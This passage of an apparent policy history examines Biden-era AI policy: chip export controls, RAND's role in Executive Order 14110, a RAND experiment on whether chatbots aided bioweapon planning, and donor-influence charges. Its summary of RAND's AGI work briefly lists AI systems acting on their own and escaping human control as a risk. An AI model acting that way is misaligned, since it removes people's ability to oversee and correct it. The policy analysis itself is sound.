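Klein also doubted the controls had left much room for coordination with China. He thought cutting off the chips for the most important technology of the age was bound to make China a fiercer competitor. Buchanan, whose early academic work was about how countries misread each other's intentions, accepted that China probably saw the controls as hostile. But he noted that he had gone to Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI safety with Chinese officials. At the time, he called those talks candid and constructive, and said they changed nothing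 about the chip controls.

### "What should we do?"

Klein's main objection was that the policies didn't match the claims about AI. People in AI policy would tell him that perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, but their answers became vague when he asked what to do about it. The Biden administration had done very little to hold the technology back. Almost all of its measures were voluntary, except for a requirement to share test results, which one chief executive estimated took one employee about one day a year. Klein wondered whether the debate was about anything besides chips and rhetoric.

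Buchanan replied that the administration had been building a foundation for a technology that would arrive after it left office. He said a person can see from a graph that a technology is coming without having "the 14-point plan" for 2027. In his view, chip controls were worth doing early in any case. Beyond those controls, the government needed people and institutions that understood the technology, such as the AI Safety Institute. A later administration could then decide whether to make the institute's tests compulsory.

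This is a reasonable defense of the safety policy. In 2023 nobody knew how to test reliably for most of the dangers, and a badly designed law could have required the wrong tests for years. Congress would also have had to pass it. Other critics thought the administration wanted too much control over AI. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who advised Trump, claimed that senior officials had told him in May 2024 that they would let only two or three large companies control AI. Buchanan remembered one meeting with him, about startups and competition, and cited the administration's record. That record better supports Buchanan, since the administration never restricted who could train or publish a model.

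The defense is much weaker on jobs. Klein asked what the White House had planned for large-scale unemployment. Buchanan said officials had talked to economists, but that it was "more of an intellectual exercise" than a policy one, because nothing would happen before 2025 and Congress wouldn't act. Klein said policies begin as intellectual exercises, and Buchanan agreed. Officials could have written down some options without Congress or certainty about the future, and doing so would have been an obvious part of any foundation.

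The foundation was also weak because the administration built it almost entirely from executive actions and voluntary agreements, which a new president can cancel on his first day. Someone who expected AGI during the next presidency, and knew that Trump might win, had a strong reason to look for something more durable. The administration may not have had a more durable option, given how little Congress passed on AI in those years.

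Klein's objection also assumes the urgency is justified. Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, accused Klein of being far too certain that AGI was imminent. But a government doesn't need certainty to prepare. Even a one in five chance of AGI within four years would deserve more planning than most things a White House plans for.

Sullivan's beliefs may explain the policies better than Buchanan's. In the summer of 2025, Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that transformative AI within a couple of years was "a distinct possibility" and that the government should plan for it. He didn't think it was certain by 2027, 2028 or 2030, because very smart people disagreed. He had widely shared *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and improve explosively, and had called people to ask how realistic it was. Some technologists told him it was entirely credible, and others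 were less convinced.

Buchanan took the risk of losing control of AI seriously, but found it too "imponderable" to start with. He preferred to work on concrete problems such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and thought that solving those would leave the government better prepared for the larger danger. He wanted the government to have regulatory rules and tools ready, and to decide whether to use them depending on how the technology developed.

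That is very close to what the administration did. If Sullivan held the same view in office, that would explain the gap Klein noticed. Buchanan thought something like AGI was likely to arrive soon, but he worked for people who thought it was only possible, and they approved policies that would be sensible in either case.

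## RAND under Matheny: the 2023 executive order and research on AGI

Jason Matheny left the White House about a year before it took up the risks of frontier AI in 2023. By then he was running RAND, and he and Jeff Alstott, another former White House official, were advising Congress on how to regulate the most powerful AI models. By some accounts, RAND staff also helped write the safety rules in the executive order that Biden signed that October.

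### New work at an old institution

Matheny took over RAND in July 2022, and in a profile it published a few weeks later he described two problems he wanted it to work on. The first was that somebody could make a new virus from scratch for $100,000, while developing a vaccine cost more than $1 billion, and nobody knew how to remove this 10,000-to-1 advantage for the attacker. The second was China. He said RAND's economists, linguists and political scientists had understood the Soviet Union better than anyone else in the country during the Cold War, and he wanted the same depth on China. Both were old concerns of his, and AI wasn't his main example of either.

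Alstott's center shows the change at RAND most clearly. According to RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, it and the Meselson Center, a biosecurity center it later merged with, were the first two centers in the Global and Emerging Risks division. Alstott told Schneider that his center's mission was "beat China and don't die" and that it had 50 to 100 people, depending on how one counts.

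Alstott came to policy from science, with a Cambridge doctorate on complex networks and publications on animal behavior and computational neuroscience, according to SCAI. At IARPA he ran research on AI, biosecurity and forecasting, and helped lead working groups on how US intelligence agencies should collect and analyze information about AI. He joined RAND after his posts at the NSC and OSTP, but still did some government work as an expert for the National Science Foundation.

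RAND also hired senior people from the Pentagon and the State Department. Jim Mitre, who was running the Global and Emerging Risks division in 2025, left a career on Wall Street after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He held several leadership jobs at the Pentagon and helped set up its Chief Digital and AI Office, according to RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025). Chorev, who now runs the division, was previously second in command of the State Department's policy planning staff.

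Some of the new work came from people already at RAND. Michael Mazarr, a national security scholar there, said in RAND's *How Societies Can Succeed in the AI Era* (2026) that he and several colleagues had moved into AI about two and a half years earlier, which would be around the end of 2023. RAND wanted people who knew international relations to work on a subject that had mostly been left to technical specialists.

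Alstott told Schneider that some researchers write 300 pages when the policymaker needs one. He tries to find out who will make a decision ("Bob sitting in that chair") and to write for that person. He doesn't use social media, and he said his center's conversations and impact went well beyond what it published. That may well be an effective way to work, but it leaves outsiders very little evidence for judging RAND's influence.

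### What Matheny and Alstott told Congress

In his March 2023 testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny told a Senate committee that AI was hard for the government to handle because companies outside the usual national security system were developing it, it moved faster than agencies could reorganise, and most of the people able to assess it worked in the private sector. A RAND newsletter reported that he had warned of new cyberweapons, large disinformation attacks and advanced biological weapons, and proposed eight actions.

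In his April testimony, *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) told another Senate committee that he lay awake worrying that AI could be used to develop cyberweapons and biological weapons that have no reliable defense. He thought those most likely to do this would use a model stolen from the United States or built with American chips. This gave senators a safety reason to care where American technology went, which his 2020 testimony had not.

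*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott's (2023) testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, built on Matheny's testimony. Alstott warned that AI could speed the spread of biological, cyber and nuclear weapons, and also of "progressively more general intelligence". The last item is unusual because it treats more capable AI as a threat in itself. He argued that the government needed to monitor the computers a model runs on, its training and its release. Nobody can stop a model from spreading once its developer has published it online.

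He made six recommendations, and Biden signed Executive Order 14110 six weeks later. The table compares the recommendations with Section 4 of the order, which covers safety and security (Federal Register, 2023).

| Subject | What Alstott recommended | What Section 4 ordered | How close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large computing clusters | Owners of clusters with, for example, more than 10,000 advanced chips must report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations on them | Owners must report clusters above 10^20 operations a second; the Commerce Department must propose rules making cloud companies report foreigners who train large models | Partial: no duty to secure clusters or check American customers |
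| Theft of models | Developers must protect models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers must tell the government how they protect models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same threshold, weaker duty |
| Safety tests | Independent assessors examine a model before training, during it and before release, and unsafe models can be held back | Developers must give the government the results of their safety tests | Weak: nobody can hold a model back |
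| Sharing problems | A safe harbor where companies and agencies can report safety and security problems to each other | An advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure, which can give advice on responding to incidents | Very weak: no safe harbor |
| Buyers of synthetic DNA | Companies selling synthetic DNA, or machines that make it, must check their customers | OSTP must set standards for checking customers; agencies must require the researchers they fund to buy from companies that follow them | Close, but limited to federally funded buyers |
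| Dangerous DNA sequences | Companies must screen orders above a set length, for example 50 base pairs, the units of DNA | The same standards cover screening of sequences, with no length given | Close, with the same limit |

Senator Ted Cruz later wrote that the order captured all six recommendations. The order addresses at least five of the six subjects, but does much less about most of them than Alstott wanted. Alstott compared his proposed safety reviews to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches. He told the subcommittee that the government could give a model a green or a red light, but under the order a company could release a model whatever its tests showed.

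The reason for the difference was probably legal. Biden could use existing law to demand information, but he would most likely have needed Congress to create a license for AI models. His power over grants explains the DNA provisions. A university that wanted federal money for life-sciences research would have to buy DNA from a company that screened its orders, but a private laboratory spending its own money would not.

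The order's threshold for clusters was also ten times the size in Alstott's example, equivalent to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A company could have trained a model with 10^26 operations in a few months on a third as many chips, and would have had to report the model but not the cluster. Unlike Alstott's testimony, the order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

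### What the resemblance can show

The best evidence that Alstott influenced the order is that both texts use the number 10^26 for the same purpose. But he described it as several times larger than the figure for any earlier AI system. Anyone who wanted a round number that would leave existing models alone and regulate the next generation would have chosen 10^26 or a number close to it.

The dates are also a problem, because an order this long has to pass through many departments, and officials may have written much of Section 4 before Alstott testified. He had recently worked at the White House and still had a government post, so he could have known what officials were considering and recommended it in public. If RAND staff were already helping with the draft in September, the testimony and the order would resemble each other because some of the same people worked on both, and the resemblance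 couldn't serve as separate evidence of RAND's role in the drafting.

Documents from well before the order are a better test than those from six weeks before it. The order directed the government's standards institute to help make AI test beds available, much as Matheny had asked Congress three years earlier, in 2020, though the match is modest. His eight proposals of March 2023 also came well before the order, and before the companies' voluntary promises that July.

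The DNA provisions are weak evidence of who influenced whom, because the idea was popular. IARPA was already funding ways to detect dangerous DNA orders when Matheny ran it. At the September hearing, Dewey Murdick, CSET's executive director, also favored screening DNA sequences, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). The order directed OSTP to draw on existing government guidance. The White House would probably have included something similar without hearing from RAND.

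### Conflicting accounts of RAND's part

On 13 September 2024, Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent Matheny a letter that relied heavily on a December 2023 Politico article (Senate Commerce Committee 2024). Cruz wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted", days before Biden signed the order, that RAND helped the White House draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. But in Cruz's summary of the article, a senior information scientist and others at RAND had supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4. The scientist was probably Alstott, who had that job title when he testified, although the letter doesn't name him at that point.

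These accounts conflict less than Cruz suggests. A recommendation can be draft text, and RAND could fairly call it initial if officials later rewrote it. The dispute is over how much of RAND's text survived, and neither the spokesperson's phrase nor the word "substantial" is precise enough to show that.

After Biden left office, a RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. This doesn't contradict the earlier acknowledgment that RAND helped, since Matheny could have left the drafting entirely to his staff. But he ran the organisation and had spent the spring telling senators that AI needed this kind of attention, so "no role" can be accurate about the drafting and still understate what he did for the policy.

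The part of Section 4 of the order on AI-generated content calls for reports and guidance on how to label and detect it, and the labelling guidance for agencies covers only the government's own content. Cruz's letter describes the order as a plan to control what Americans can see and share, so it is a more reliable guide to the dispute than to the order. In the same letter, Cruz makes a separate attack on RAND's donors and its ties to AI companies.

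Most likely, RAND staff gave the White House text for parts of Section 4, and officials cut it to what the law allowed and chose some of the numbers themselves. That would make RAND an important contributor, though the White House had other sources of advice and had already obtained promises on testing from the companies. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail and identify everyone who had worked on the order. A full answer, with dated drafts, would be better evidence of that role than any of the public statements.

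### Could a chatbot help make a biological weapon?

Alstott told the September hearing that existing AI models could assist with attacks that would cause pandemics. He also said RAND was still running an experiment to measure the risk. The results later gave his warning little support.

The researchers played terrorists or other non-state attackers planning a biological attack in a realistic scenario, some with the help of a large language model and some without. RAND's *Analyzing the Rise of AI* reports no statistically significant difference in how viable the two groups' plans were.

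That doesn't quite contradict what Alstott had said, since a model can assist someone without giving them a better plan than they could have made with a search engine. The models may also have provided a small improvement that the experiment didn't detect. The experiment measured plans, and many people who can write a plan couldn't carry it out in a laboratory. Most importantly, it covered only models from 2023, so it can't refute Alstott's prediction to the senators that the risk would grow as the technology changed.

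At the same hearing, Murdick had said that the information needed to make dangerous pathogens was already very easy to get, so a chatbot would add little and other measures probably deserved priority. Alstott thought information was the last barrier. Someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb still has to obtain the fissile material, he said, whereas every human cell can serve as a factory for a virus. His view implies that testing chatbots and screening DNA orders are both necessary, and he recommended both. Murdick's view implies that screening will do more good than testing.

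The two also differed on more general AI. Murdick said that superintelligent systems didn't exist and that nobody really knew how to build them, though he wanted the government to watch for signs that this was changing. CSET's current leaders, then, don't necessarily share the concerns of its founding director.

The experiment has some bearing on the debate about human extinction, because an engineered pandemic is the route to extinction that Matheny has worried about longest. It suggests that the language models of 2023 had not increased that danger much. RAND published a finding that weakened the case its president had been making to Congress, which is good evidence that his views didn't dictate its results. RAND has continued to work on the question with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

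### Five problems and no forecast

In RAND's best-known paper on AGI, published in 2025, Mitre and Joel Predd, a senior engineer, describe five problems that AGI would create for national security. A country might suddenly acquire a decisive "wonder weapon". The balance of power might shift. Terrorists or other rogue actors might be able to develop new weapons of mass destruction. AI systems might act on their own and escape human control. And the race for AGI might make the world less stable, even if nobody wins it.

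Mitre and Predd argue that policies aimed at one of these problems can easily make another worse. Mitre gives two examples in RAND's interview about the paper. A government program modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would make sense if a country's only goal were to reach AGI first, but China might respond by racing too, which would raise the risk of conflict. A moratorium would reduce the danger of losing control of an AI system, but China or another country might carry on, get ahead and turn the technology into a weapon. They conclude that a sensible strategy has to consider all five problems without putting too much weight on any one.

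The paper does not predict whether or when AGI will arrive. Asked how AI would develop over the next five years, Mitre said he didn't know. He had heard from many people at the forefront of the field that AGI might be close, found this plausible, and thought the consequences would be serious enough to justify preparing now. This weak expectation of AGI suits an organisation whose clients disagree about the technology.

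It also leaves out when AGI might arrive, which a planner badly needs to know. If AGI is two years away, the government has to work with the laws and agencies it has, but with twenty years it could train a generation of experts and negotiate treaties. Mitre's immediate advice in the interview was to avoid surprise by tracking what AI can do and what that means for security. That is sensible under any forecast, but it doesn't help a president decide whether to slow the technology down or speed it up.

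Alstott told Schneider that his median date for AI able to do every economically and militarily relevant task as well as a person was in the early 2040s. That is much later than Buchanan's expectation of something like AGI within a few years, though Alstott's definition is stricter. He would rather have a research center assign some of its staff to each of several possible timelines than have everyone plan around his date.

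Alstott wanted strict rules for frontier models in 2023, though in 2025 he estimated that full AGI was more than fifteen years away. His testimony was mainly about biological weapons, which a system far less capable than AGI might help someone make.

### Is winning the point?

Some of RAND's work since 2023 still treats AI as a national competition. One project looked for ways to keep AI in America, a goal that would make just as much sense to someone with no interest in AI safety. Alstott told Schneider that the United States hosted about 75 percent of the world's computing power for frontier AI, but that the American grid couldn't supply enough electricity to keep it there as it grew. He had a team list every energy policy a president could carry out without Congress, estimate how many gigawatts each would add, and rank them. After about a year, the team found that upgrading power plants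 already on the grid, and deregulating their use, would do more than fixing the shortage of gas turbines.

Similarly, he thought the United States should have recruited DeepSeek's researchers before China took away their passports. He said the company had bought its chips before the export controls properly took effect.

In their work on AGI, RAND's strategists take the rivalry with China for granted, but most of them doubt that AGI would give either country a lasting victory. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller dispute the idea that whoever crosses the AGI threshold first will improve its systems explosively and dominate everyone else. A government that believes this will neglect everything except winning, and it may misread its rival because both sides would be guessing about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to compete,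 but to give priority to avoiding a war and coping with whatever shocks AI brings.

Chorev and Ahmed are also doubtful because they think China and America will keep needing other countries' resources and markets, however good their AI is. They expect smaller powers to fare worse, since none of them has the combination of chips, money, talent and energy that frontier AI requires. In RAND's *How Societies Can Succeed in the AI Era* (2026), Mazarr argues that the countries that thrive may be those whose societies best absorb the changes AI brings, not necessarily those with the best models or the largest data centers.

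RAND's staff differ on how AI might affect cyberwarfare. In March 2025 Mitre told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might give a large advantage to whoever got it first. According to The Washington Times (2025), his example was a system extremely good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyberdefenses. But seven RAND researchers, including Frelinger and Mueller, concluded that AI could in the long run help defenders fix many of the weaknesses that favor attackers in cyberspace today. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* summarises their report, which also warns the Pentagon against assuming that America will have an unassailable lead.

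Some of this disagreement comes from different assumptions. Mitre was describing what a sudden jump in ability might do before anyone could respond, while the seven researchers assumed that rivals would adapt. If such a jump is possible, the advice to concentrate on stability looks dangerous, because a country that followed it could lose everything at once. If it isn't, warnings about wonder weapons may do harm by feeding the fears that Frelinger and Mueller worry about. Mitre recommends preparing for the weapon without organising the whole strategy around it. That is reasonable, though officials who hear about a wonder weapon may forget the other four problems.

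RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) departs furthest from the competition frame. It applies Mitre and Predd's five problems to relations with China and argues that neither country can manage the misuse of AGI alone. It cites a November 2024 agreement in which American and Chinese leaders said that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The paper calls the agreement modest but a possible basis for further cooperation. It bases its case for cooperation on American interests and still treats China as the main rival. Officials who accepted the competition frame could therefore take its advice without changing their view of China.

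It is hard to say how much of this Matheny caused. Almost any president of RAND would have expanded its work on AI after ChatGPT, and Alstott says his center has repeatedly dropped a topic because other think tanks had taken it up. Biology is a better sign of Matheny's influence. RAND lists eight research areas for the merged center, and three concern biology, including "mirror life". These hypothetical organisms, built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, might endanger people, animals and plants. Neither ChatGPT nor rivalry with China would have led a think tank to study them. Matheny has worked on catastrophic biological risk for two decades, though the donors who pay for much of the center's research may have shared his interest.

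## Who paid for the moves, and the charge of donor influence

One of those donors was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the grant-maker that had also paid to start CSET. Its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so critics such as Senator Cruz suspect that people with money in AI companies were shaping federal AI policy.

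### The grants

The table lists Open Philanthropy's main grants to the two institutions and their stated purposes.

| Award date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million over five years | Launching the center |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.92 million over three years | General support |
| 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | A technology policy training program and a research fund |
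| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| April 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million | The same training program and research fund |
| After July 2024 | RAND | $6 million | Alstott's Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million | Training, RAND's graduate school, a China studies center and the research fund |
| Undated | RAND | $14 million | Biosecurity |

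Reports disagree about the total granted to CSET. The three grants add up to $101.92 million, according to figures in Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, and a shorter Good Ventures notice. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives $97 million, which matches the original $55 million plus the $42 million increase that CSET announced. But the two 2021 grants add up to $46.92 million. CSET and its donor may have counted part of the January money differently, and the gap of about $5 million hardly affects the argument.

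Open Philanthropy promised CSET this money between 2019 and 2021. It was enough to fund the center through 2025, according to *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025* in The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper. Only the founding grant could have paid for the chip papers that Khan and his colleagues published in 2020. By the time of the August 2021 grant, Matheny had been at the White House for five months.

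When Open Philanthropy founded CSET, it thought national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races much more dangerous. Its reasons for founding the center had little to do with beating China. It also worried that CSET might draw regulators to AI too early. But it expected CSET's people to move into policy jobs, since it listed preparing staff for "key roles within the policy community" among the center's goals.

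Buchanan directed CSET's CyberAI Project, which had a different main backer, the Hewlett Foundation. CSET started the project with Hewlett money in January 2020. Hewlett later raised its support to $5 million over five years, according to CSET.

Open Philanthropy gave RAND far more money under Matheny than it had before. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* describes the $103,000 that the couple's foundation gave RAND in 2014 for a study of marijuana legalisation. Open Philanthropy also once gave RAND $30,751 to explore ways of checking that AI systems are reliable. The gifts in the table to RAND under Matheny total $41 million.

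Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend these gifts. When it gave him $5.5 million for training and research, it said his work at IARPA, CSET and the White House had impressed it. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*, he put a later gift into Alstott's center. Open Philanthropy also reports that he put the largest gift into biosecurity. The donor therefore had little formal control, but a president who hopes for another gift has a reason to spend the last one in ways the donor will like.

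Cruz put the 2023 total at $16 million, which matches that year's two gifts for work on AI and other new technologies. That was less than 5 percent of RAND's annual revenue, so RAND as a whole could have managed without it much more easily than CSET could have without its founding grant. The larger gift, listed in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, came in October 2023. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 at the end of that month, so the gift can't have paid for much of RAND's work on the order.

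### How Matheny hired Buchanan

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 lets federal offices borrow people from universities and nonprofits for jobs that are hard to fill. The Washington Examiner obtained documents on Buchanan's posting through a freedom of information request. Combined with Buchanan's own account, they show how it worked:

1. Matheny, by then at the White House, chose Buchanan to help with AI policy.
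2. Buchanan took leave from his professorship, and Georgetown remained his employer.
3. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits.
4. At the end of each month, the federal government paid Georgetown back.

Taxpayers paid for Buchanan's work at the White House, and Georgetown only advanced the money. This matters because people often describe IPA postings as a way for donors to pay officials, and some are. The Examiner's report doesn't cover Chhabra. Khan's visiting post at the University of Maryland suggests he may have had an arrangement similar to Buchanan's, but the post alone doesn't prove it.

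Matheny picked someone who had worked for him at CSET. Managers who need a rare kind of specialist often hire someone they know, but this practice helps explain why so few institutions supplied so many of the officials.

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed the law and the ethics rules, and that he reported only to Biden and his senior aides. He added that Trump had also used the law to hire AI experts.

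The IPA also allows the outside organisation to pay, and this arrangement concerned Cruz more. In July 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department. The White House had announced that agencies had finished all the work the executive order required of them by April but had hired only 150 people for AI jobs, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*. Cruz inferred that outside fellows must have done much of the work. He asked the agencies to identify anyone they had brought in under the IPA to help, as Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported. His question was reasonable, but existing employees could also have done the work.

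### The Horizon Institute

The Horizon Institute for Public Service turned this kind of move into a regular program. It trains specialists, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and pays them while they work in government or at think tanks.

Horizon co-founder Remco Zwetsloot helped launch CSET after a few months as a contractor for OpenAI. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled recruiting for CSET in 2019 and meeting people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. He recalled that hiring them was risky and that he had few programs to send them to. The other co-founder, Joan Gass, had worked in education and consulting, and GFI's biography of her, *Joan Gass*, doesn't mention CSET. But Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports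 that Horizon's senior director for programs also came from CSET.

Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship program because Zwetsloot didn't yet have a nonprofit, and it paid almost $3 million for the 2022 fellows. Zwetsloot says he ran the project independently. Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, look for a host office, and work there for one or two years. The Horizon Institute for Public Service uses donors' money to pay their salary and benefits while they work in government, but the host office directs their work.

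*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, October 2023) summarised reporting that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, including one with each of the three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation. The Horizon Institute for Public Service has since grown a good deal. It had placed more than 80 fellows by early 2026 and planned to place 35 more that year, according to its job notice *Senior Program Associate*. It also added a senior level for people with about 12 years' experience or more, who would advise senior decision-makers, according to its *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

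It's hard to tell how much Horizon still depends on Moskovitz and Tuna. Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023. The largest grants Horizon received in 2024 were $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Both manage donor-advised funds, which pass on other people's money, and the public filings don't show whose money it was.

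Cruz wrote in September 2024 that Matheny sat on Horizon's board. The Examiner later described this as a past seat on Horizon's advisory board. Advisory boards don't usually control money or hiring, but either seat would connect Matheny, RAND's president, to an organisation that sends fellows to RAND.

Some fellows have worked on the policies that concern critics. A fellow at the Commerce Department bureau that writes export rules studied whether export controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office didn't say whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that fellows shouldn't work on policies their funders have an interest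 in.

Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its donors and fellows hold a wide range of views, and that the host offices decide what the fellows do. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from anyone who wants to use the program to get a particular policy. These are sensible safeguards against a donor giving instructions, but a donor who wants Congress to pay more attention to AI can still get that by paying for AI specialists, whatever the specialists believe.

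Horizon's influence can't explain the October 2022 chip controls, though. Biden had approved them by early 2022, before Horizon could have placed enough fellows to affect the decision, and none of the six officials needed its help to reach the White House.

### Premises of the conflict-of-interest charge

Put together, the charge is roughly this:

1. Moskovitz had a large stake in Anthropic.
2. The grant-maker he financed paid for CSET and for part of RAND.
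3. People from those institutions entered the government or helped it write policy.
4. The government adopted policies that Anthropic favored.
5. Therefore, the donor's financial interest influenced those policies.

Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. His stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. But Open Philanthropy had founded CSET two years before that first round, so it can't have done so to raise the value of his Anthropic shares. The researchers had also published their main arguments about chips and compute in 2020, before he invested. Open Philanthropy did have an earlier connection to the industry, a $30 million commitment to OpenAI in 2017. The charge fits the money for RAND much better, because Moskovitz already owned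 the Anthropic stake when those gifts began.

The grants aren't in dispute, but Cruz misdescribed the donor. In his letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, he called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. Moskovitz and Tuna, not those companies, financed it.

The claim about people is true of Matheny, Buchanan, Khan and Chhabra, who all came to the Biden White House from CSET, but not of McGuire, who came from the congressional commission, or of Sullivan and Biden, who made the final decisions. Chhabra's present job at Anthropic makes the connection look closer than it was, because he joined the company only after leaving the government in 2025. He could hardly have planned his career around Anthropic when he worked on the first chip controls in 2021, because the company was new. The suspicion that he favored a company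 he hoped to join is more plausible for the policies of late 2024 and January 2025, when Anthropic was much larger. To support it, critics would need evidence that he was already discussing a job there.

The claim about Anthropic's wishes is the weakest of the four premises, at least for the 2022 controls. The Examiner's evidence is a 2025 letter in which Anthropic urged the new Trump administration to keep the export controls, but that doesn't show what the company wanted in 2021. Trump later rescinded the worldwide rule of January 2025, which the Examiner calls "the rule restricting chip exports". That wording makes it sound as if he had abolished Buchanan's 2022 controls.

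The 2022 controls made it harder for Chinese companies to compete with Anthropic, but also with Google, Meta and OpenAI. Because the controls helped the whole US industry, they were a poor way to favor one young company in it.

In a letter to the National Science Foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz argued that the executive order's burdensome reporting rules would protect powerful and established AI companies. Rules can do this when small companies can't afford to comply. But the order's main reporting duties applied to developers training exceptionally large models, so they burdened companies like Anthropic first and didn't affect most of their smaller competitors. Cruz's argument would be stronger if the order had led to licensing, which Alstott had recommended but Biden didn't impose.

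Even if all four premises were true, they wouldn't prove the conclusion. Sullivan wanted to limit China's access to advanced technology, and Trump's officials had started doing so before Anthropic existed. To show that a donor's shares affected the decision, someone would need evidence of an instruction, a promise, or a choice that officials would otherwise have made differently. The published documents on Buchanan's hiring contain no such evidence.

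### Matheny's seat at Anthropic

A stronger complaint than donor influence is conflict of interest. In September 2023 Anthropic named Matheny as one of five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. RAND was then, or soon would be, helping the White House with an order that put new duties on companies like Anthropic. The head of an organisation that advises on rules for an industry shouldn't also oversee a company in it, unless he stays out of the advisory work and says so publicly. RAND was also connected to OpenAI through Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, according to Cruz's letter.

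In September 2024 Cruz described Matheny as a current trustee. His only evidence was Anthropic's announcement from a year earlier, so Matheny's membership in September 2024 is unconfirmed. His membership in the autumn of 2023 matters more for the executive order.

RAND replied that Matheny had no role in crafting the order. If that's right, the problem is smaller, but it remains because his staff did contribute and he knew about their work. The Washington Examiner reported that he told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action due the following week. But the order gave Anthropic new obligations and no obvious favors, so this looks more like a failure to keep two roles apart than an attempt to enrich the company.

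### Donors who already agreed

The Examiner also mentions that donors often support people who already agree with them, an explanation that fits the evidence better. Matheny published his paper on human extinction twelve years before Open Philanthropy funded CSET. When announcing that funding, Open Philanthropy praised him as "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and said he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. It didn't need to tell him what to care about, which also explains why it was comfortable giving him millions of dollars at RAND to spend as he chose.

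Its money still made a difference, because funding can give a rich couple's priorities more weight than other people's without anyone changing their mind or breaking a rule. Suppose two equally good groups of researchers had looked for funding in 2019, one to study AI and chips and the other to study cheap drones, and only the first had received $55 million. By the time a new president's staff went looking for ideas, the first group would have had dozens of researchers and many detailed reports, while the second might have published very little. CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and over 120 reports before it was three years old.

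But a donor that chooses people for their general outlook can't be sure what they will do in office. Open Philanthropy had hoped to make officials less preoccupied with technological superiority. Three years later, several people it had funded at CSET helped design a policy meant to give America as large a lead as possible.

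## What happened to the policies after these officials left government

All six officials had left the White House by the time Donald Trump returned to it in January 2025. Their departure is a rough test of their influence, because policies that depended on them should have ended when they left. Trump revoked Biden's AI order and later let China buy chips that Biden had banned, but other controls outlasted the people who designed them. In 2026, Trump's officials began to worry about dangerous AI models for their own reasons.

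### The former officials in 2026

McGuire is the most visible of the six. The Council on Foreign Relations lists about fifteen broadcasts and articles that featured him between 16 and 24 November 2026, mostly about Nvidia and China. He set out his position in the Council's *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, the transcript of a December 2025 briefing. He frames AI as a competition with China, and thinks China matches or beats America on data, talent, algorithms, electricity and applications, which leaves computing hardware as the one big American advantage.

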